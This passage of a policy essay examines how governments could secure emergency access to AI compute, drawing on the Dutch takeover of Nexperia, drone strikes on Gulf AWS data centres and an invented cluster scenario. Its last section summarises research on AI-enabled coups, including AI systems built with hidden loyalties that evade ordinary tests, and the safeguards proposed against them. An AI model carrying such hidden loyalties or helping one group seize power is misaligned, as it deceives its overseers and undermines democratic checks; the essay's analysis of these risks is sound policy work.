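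The EU Chips Act is less intrusive than the US Defense Production Act because companies know the terms before they accept the benefits. It is also a weak tool for redirecting frontier compute, because European factories make few of the most advanced AI chips and the Act doesn't let the Commission claim time in a data centre. National governments may have older and blunter laws of their own, such as the one the Dutch government used against the chip maker Nexperia in 2025.

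Britain has no close equivalent of a rated order for compute. The nearest is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers can use these regulations to requisition property, with or without compensation, so in principle they could take over a British data centre. But they must show that the need is urgent and that existing laws may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government used this power in the Act's first 20 years, even during the pandemic. It might secure a cluster for a month of emergency work, but it would not help Britain get chips still on order in Taiwan.

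## What would an investor's rights add in a crisis?

No government has publicly commandeered part of a frontier cluster. The closest case is Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen that makes much simpler chips. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took power over the company's main decisions without owning a share in it. Within a month carmakers were running short of chips.

### How the Dutch took over Nexperia's decisions

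Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company in which the Chinese state indirectly holds 30%, according to *Nexperia*, an account of the case by the Dutch law firm AMS Advocaten. In December 2024, the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. In late September 2025, it extended the restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

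The Dutch order came a day later, on 30 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker in First Use of 1952 Law* (2025). The minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law meant for wars and similar emergencies. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company linked to him. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) reports that, for up to a year, Nexperia needed the government's approval to relocate operations, dismiss executives or make other significant decisions. The minister could also reverse harmful decisions, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). In effect, the order gave the state the powers of a golden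 share without payment.

The day after the order, members of Nexperia's own board separately petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. According to the law firm CMS, the court suspended Zhang the same day, appointed an independent director and put the owner's shares under an administrator. Wingtech's holding company kept one share so it could attend shareholder meetings and see shareholder information, according to the court's summary, Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. The holding company still legally owned Nexperia, but its role was now close to an observer's.

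China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites on 4 October (Saha, 2025, *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*). A Nexperia executive in China told Yicai Global that about 70% of the company's shipments had come from its assembly and testing plant in Dongguan (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). The Dutch minister could stop the company from moving machines out of Europe, but he could not make the Dongguan plant ship its products.

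Honda's plant in Celaya, Mexico, stopped production on 28 October, according to Transport Topics' *Honda's Profit Slips as Trump's Tariffs Take Toll*. World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit* reports that Honda put the cost of the shortage at 150 billion yen, about $1 billion. The trade site SemiMedia reported that Honda also expected to sell about 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America.

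### A company in two halves

The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes this as a response to China's steps to restore supplies, which followed a trade deal with the United States. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation.

By then the company had split. The Dutch head office had stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese managers had set up their own operation. In August their chief executive said they were close to making all their chips from local supplies, according to a Chinese state outlet quoted in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026). Wingtech's revenue for the first half of 2026 fell by 94% (Global Times, *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions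 on Nexperia*, 2026). The rest of Nexperia was growing again, with third-quarter revenue up 9.3% on the previous quarter to $389 million (ANP, *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak*, 2026).

Each side has since turned to the courts in its own country. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering in Nexperia's business, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Wingtech says the fines could reach €300 million and that the ruling has no legal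 effect in China. The court-appointed officials may now look for investors to take a minority or majority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

The intervention probably helped to keep technology and production in Europe, though nobody knows how much Zhang would have moved. But it failed to secure chips in an emergency, which was the Act's stated purpose. A Dutch shareholding wouldn't have changed that. The government might have noticed the disputed transactions earlier if it had the right to see the accounts, but it would have had no more power in Dongguan. The Chinese state's reported stake in Wingtech was no more useful to Beijing, which got its bargaining power from export controls.

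### Gulf data centres in the war with Iran

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a strike near a third data centre damaged it, according to AWS's account in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region went offline, Tom's Hardware reported in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. AWS builds these zones so that customers can switch to another if one fails, and losing two at once removes much of that protection. Banks, payment services and delivery apps failed across the region.

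Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the US military runs some work on AWS, but that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is very unlikely that Iran knew what was running there.

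Amazon ran the damaged sites, so the strikes did not directly test a Gulf fund's rights. But they did show that customers need somewhere else to run their work when a site fails. AWS told customers to move to regions outside the conflict. As far as the public record shows, MGX's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UAE no contractual claim on replacement capacity in Texas.

The Gulf funds kept investing during the Iran war. The five biggest Gulf spenders put almost $26 billion into deals from March to May, a faster rate than over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026) reported that money still flowed to American companies, though Saudi Arabia's fund put more than twice as much into emerging markets as into developed ones. These totals cover all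 industries, but they are better evidence than the warnings at the start of the war. The Express Tribune's *Financial strain from ME war force Gulf countries to rethink investments* had then relayed a Financial Times report that some Gulf states were checking whether they could escape existing contracts by invoking force majeure (events beyond their control).

New building in the Gulf looks more doubtful. By early 2026 Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. In Axios' *The year that shook the Gulf* (2026), the head of the American power company Constellation says no one is rushing to build $20 billion data centres within reach of cheap drones. He has a commercial interest, since he sells electricity to data centres in the United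 States, but insurers and lenders will presumably share his concern.

### An invented case: 30,000 chips for 30 days

Suppose Tarn Compute, the invented company from earlier, now runs a single American cluster of 100,000 AI chips. A developer is using all of them to train a model. Attackers have broken into the software of hospitals and power companies, and the government wants 30,000 of the chips for 30 days to run AI systems that find and repair the flaws.

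That is 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $54 million at the Lambda price used earlier. If the developer kept training on the other 70,000 chips, it would do 21 days' work in the 30 days and fall nine days behind. The delay would probably be longer, because engineers arrange a large training run around a particular number of chips and would need time to rearrange it. If they couldn't, the developer would lose the whole month.

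The venture fund, the commerce department and the defence department hold the same rights in Tarn as before. A civilian cyber agency has also reserved 10,000 chips. Tarn may rent these chips to others until the agency calls for them, which it can do at a day's notice.

| Who acts | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board observer | Tells officials who is using the chips, if the observer agreement allows it | Asks the board to help | Still has no vote |
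| 10% passive shareholder | Telephones the chief executive | Has nothing to vote on | Can sell its shares |
| Golden-share holder | Can stop Tarn from moving chips abroad | Can offer a consent that Tarn wants in return for help | Still can't order Tarn to hand over chips |
| Customer with reserved capacity | Calls for its 10,000 chips | Is running its work on them | Has had about a third of the chip-hours needed |
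| Licensing authority | Has no formal say over an American cluster | Can hint at trouble with export licences | Has a weak threat if Tarn exports nothing |
| Government with a rated order | Places the order with an emergency deadline | Probably has the chips, unless Tarn contests the order | Has most of the chip-hours needed |

Only the last two contracts in this scenario, the reservation and the rated order, would get the agency any chips. The rated order depends on Congress renewing the Defense Production Act and on the agency setting a short deadline. If Tarn took the full 15 working days allowed for an ordinary DO order, nine of the 30 days would be left, enough for about 6.5 million chip-hours.

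The reservation is faster but expensive to hold in advance. Keeping 30,000 chips idle for a year would cost about $650 million at the same price, 12 times the cost of the one month the government needs. A standby contract like the cyber agency's should be much cheaper, because the chips can be rented out until the government calls for them. The developer would want a discount for accepting interruptions, and the government would in effect pay for it.

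The table understates the customer's advantage. An agency that already uses the cluster has tested its software there and cleared the staff who will run it. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude with other companies' models. A department that wins 30,000 chips on day two and has nothing ready to run on them could easily waste half the month.

### The same cluster in another country

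The same cluster could instead be abroad, with a local company owning the building and the chips. Tarn owns 60% of that company and operates the cluster, and the host state's wealth fund owns the other 40%. The home government still wants the 30,000 chips.

| Who acts | First day | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer on Tarn's board | May know what is running, if the local company reports to Tarn | Asks Tarn to approach its partner | Still has no vote |
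| 10% passive shareholder in Tarn | Telephones Tarn | Has no vote in the local company | Can sell its shares |
| Holder of Tarn's golden share | Can block new leases only if the clause covers subsidiaries | Can bargain with Tarn, but not with the host | Still can't order anyone to hand over chips |
| Customer with reserved capacity | Calls for its 10,000 chips | Has them, unless the host forbids it | May have to sue if the local company pleads force majeure |
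| Licensing authority | Checks what the export licence requires | Threatens to withhold the next shipment | Can stop new chips but can't recover the old ones |
| Home government with a rated order | Sends the order to Tarn's American office | Waits while Tarn asks the host | Has the chips only if the host agrees |
| Host state | Can forbid the transfer if its law allows | Can set a price for agreeing | Can try to run the cluster itself |

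The rated order drops from the strongest position to one of the weakest. A court might make Tarn use its 60% to help, but Tarn couldn't lawfully ignore an order from the country where the machines are. Nexperia's officials have had the same trouble with Dongguan.

Export licensing gains the most. The home government can threaten to withhold future chips, much as Nexperia's Dutch head office cut off wafers to Nexperia China. Nexperia China responded by finding Chinese suppliers, but few countries that host American AI chips could do the same, because they have no domestic substitute for the next generation. The threat works slowly, however, and a host in its own emergency may care more about keeping its current computing power than about receiving new chips the following year. The home government would do better to make emergency access a condition of the licence before the chips ship.

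In a crisis, the host state's 40% stake would give it less power than being the host does. Its directors would hear of the American request early, and they could delay a decision if the local company's rules required their consent. But the state could get the same results with an emergency law. Ownership might make the state more cautious, since its fund would lose money if American engineers left and the chips stood idle.

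### Three uses for a stake

A stake would be most useful for showing the government where capacity is. An emergency order has to go to the right company, and at a site like Abilene it isn't obvious which company that is. RUSI's researchers write that most states don't know which critical services depend on which large cloud sites, or where those sites are. An observer who receives Tarn's monthly report could answer that in an afternoon, but only for Tarn, so the government would need the same right at every large operator. Restoring President Biden's 2023 reporting rule would cover them all and make this use of a stake mostly redundant.

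Insiders mattered a great deal at Nexperia. The court acted because board members asked it to a day after the minister's order, and they could describe the conflicts of interest from personal knowledge. As far as the public accounts show, no government had appointed them. A government-appointed director might have had less credibility, because the owner could have dismissed the complaint as politics. The insiders who are useful for getting a cluster running are engineers and account managers who already know the agency's staff. A shareholder may never meet them, though a large customer does every week.

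A stake could also make refusal costly if the contract sets a penalty for it. Intel's warrants penalize a sale of its factories, and the Pentagon's loans to MP Materials work similarly. A similar covenant at Tarn might require it to provide chips within two days of a declared emergency or repay a government loan. The penalty would have to exceed what Tarn would lose by interrupting its customer, which is at least the $54 million in rent and possibly far more if the developer left. It would also have to be enforceable. The Dutch court's fines are large, but Wingtech can try to keep its assets out of that court's reach. And the penalty has to be in the contract beforehand, because a 10% holder who threatens to sell during a crisis is threatening to take a loss on its own shares.

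All three uses come from contract terms that a government could also get as a lender or customer. A stake helps mainly when the company wants investment and won't accept those terms in exchange for anything else.

### Should a president have this power?

The scenario assumes that the government wants the chips to protect hospitals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, considers governments with worse intentions. A leader who wants to seize power has always needed many other people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and some of them may refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone in an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems that ordinary tests miss. Or a few people could get exclusive access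 to AI that is far better than rival systems at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design.

Emergency access to compute bears most directly on the third. Chips determine how many copies of a model a president could run and how much work those copies could do, though chips alone wouldn't give him a powerful model. Features such as speed, secrecy and a single person in charge make a power useful in the hospital case, but they would also help someone abuse it. US Steel's golden share already gives the right of consent to Donald Trump by name. Giving one person a similar share in a compute company, with an allocation clause added, would be much more dangerous.

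One reply is that private control is no more accountable than government control, since voters can remove a president but can't remove Elon Musk from SpaceX. Davidson and his co-authors would accept much of this, since they worry about company leaders as well as officials. The lack of accountability is a good reason not to leave the matter entirely to the companies.

The risk that a chief executive will misuse an AI system is a weak reason to give the executive branch privileged access to it. A president also commands the army and the prosecutors, so the same system would be more dangerous under a president's control. Companies and governments can also restrain each other as long as they remain separate. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, and the Pentagon had to argue its case in two courts. If the Pentagon had been able to take the model and the chips quietly, judges might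 never have heard about the disagreement.

The paper's safeguards are meant to keep any one group from having sole control. AI projects should enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parts of government and society. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

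Buying from several suppliers protects the government if one company's model turns out to be disloyal, but it also lets officials replace a company that refuses an improper request. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic exposed this drawback. The safeguard therefore works best if all the suppliers are bound by the same rules on misuse, because otherwise the work goes to the least scrupulous one.

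For an order like the one to Tarn, the same principles suggest some conditions that would be fairly easy to meet. The order could name the task, the number of chips and the end date. Congress and an inspector general could receive a copy within two days, in secret if necessary. Tarn could keep a protected record of which programs ran, for auditors to inspect later, and any extension beyond 30 days could need approval from someone outside the department using the chips. The Dutch order had a few of these features. It ran for at most a year and Nexperia could challenge it in court, but the government waited 12 days to announce it.

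These conditions would not delay initial access to the chips, but they would make it harder to keep the chips after the hospitals were safe or to use them for something else. They would do little against a president who ignored them, unless Tarn's engineers could see that the order had expired and were willing to stop the jobs.
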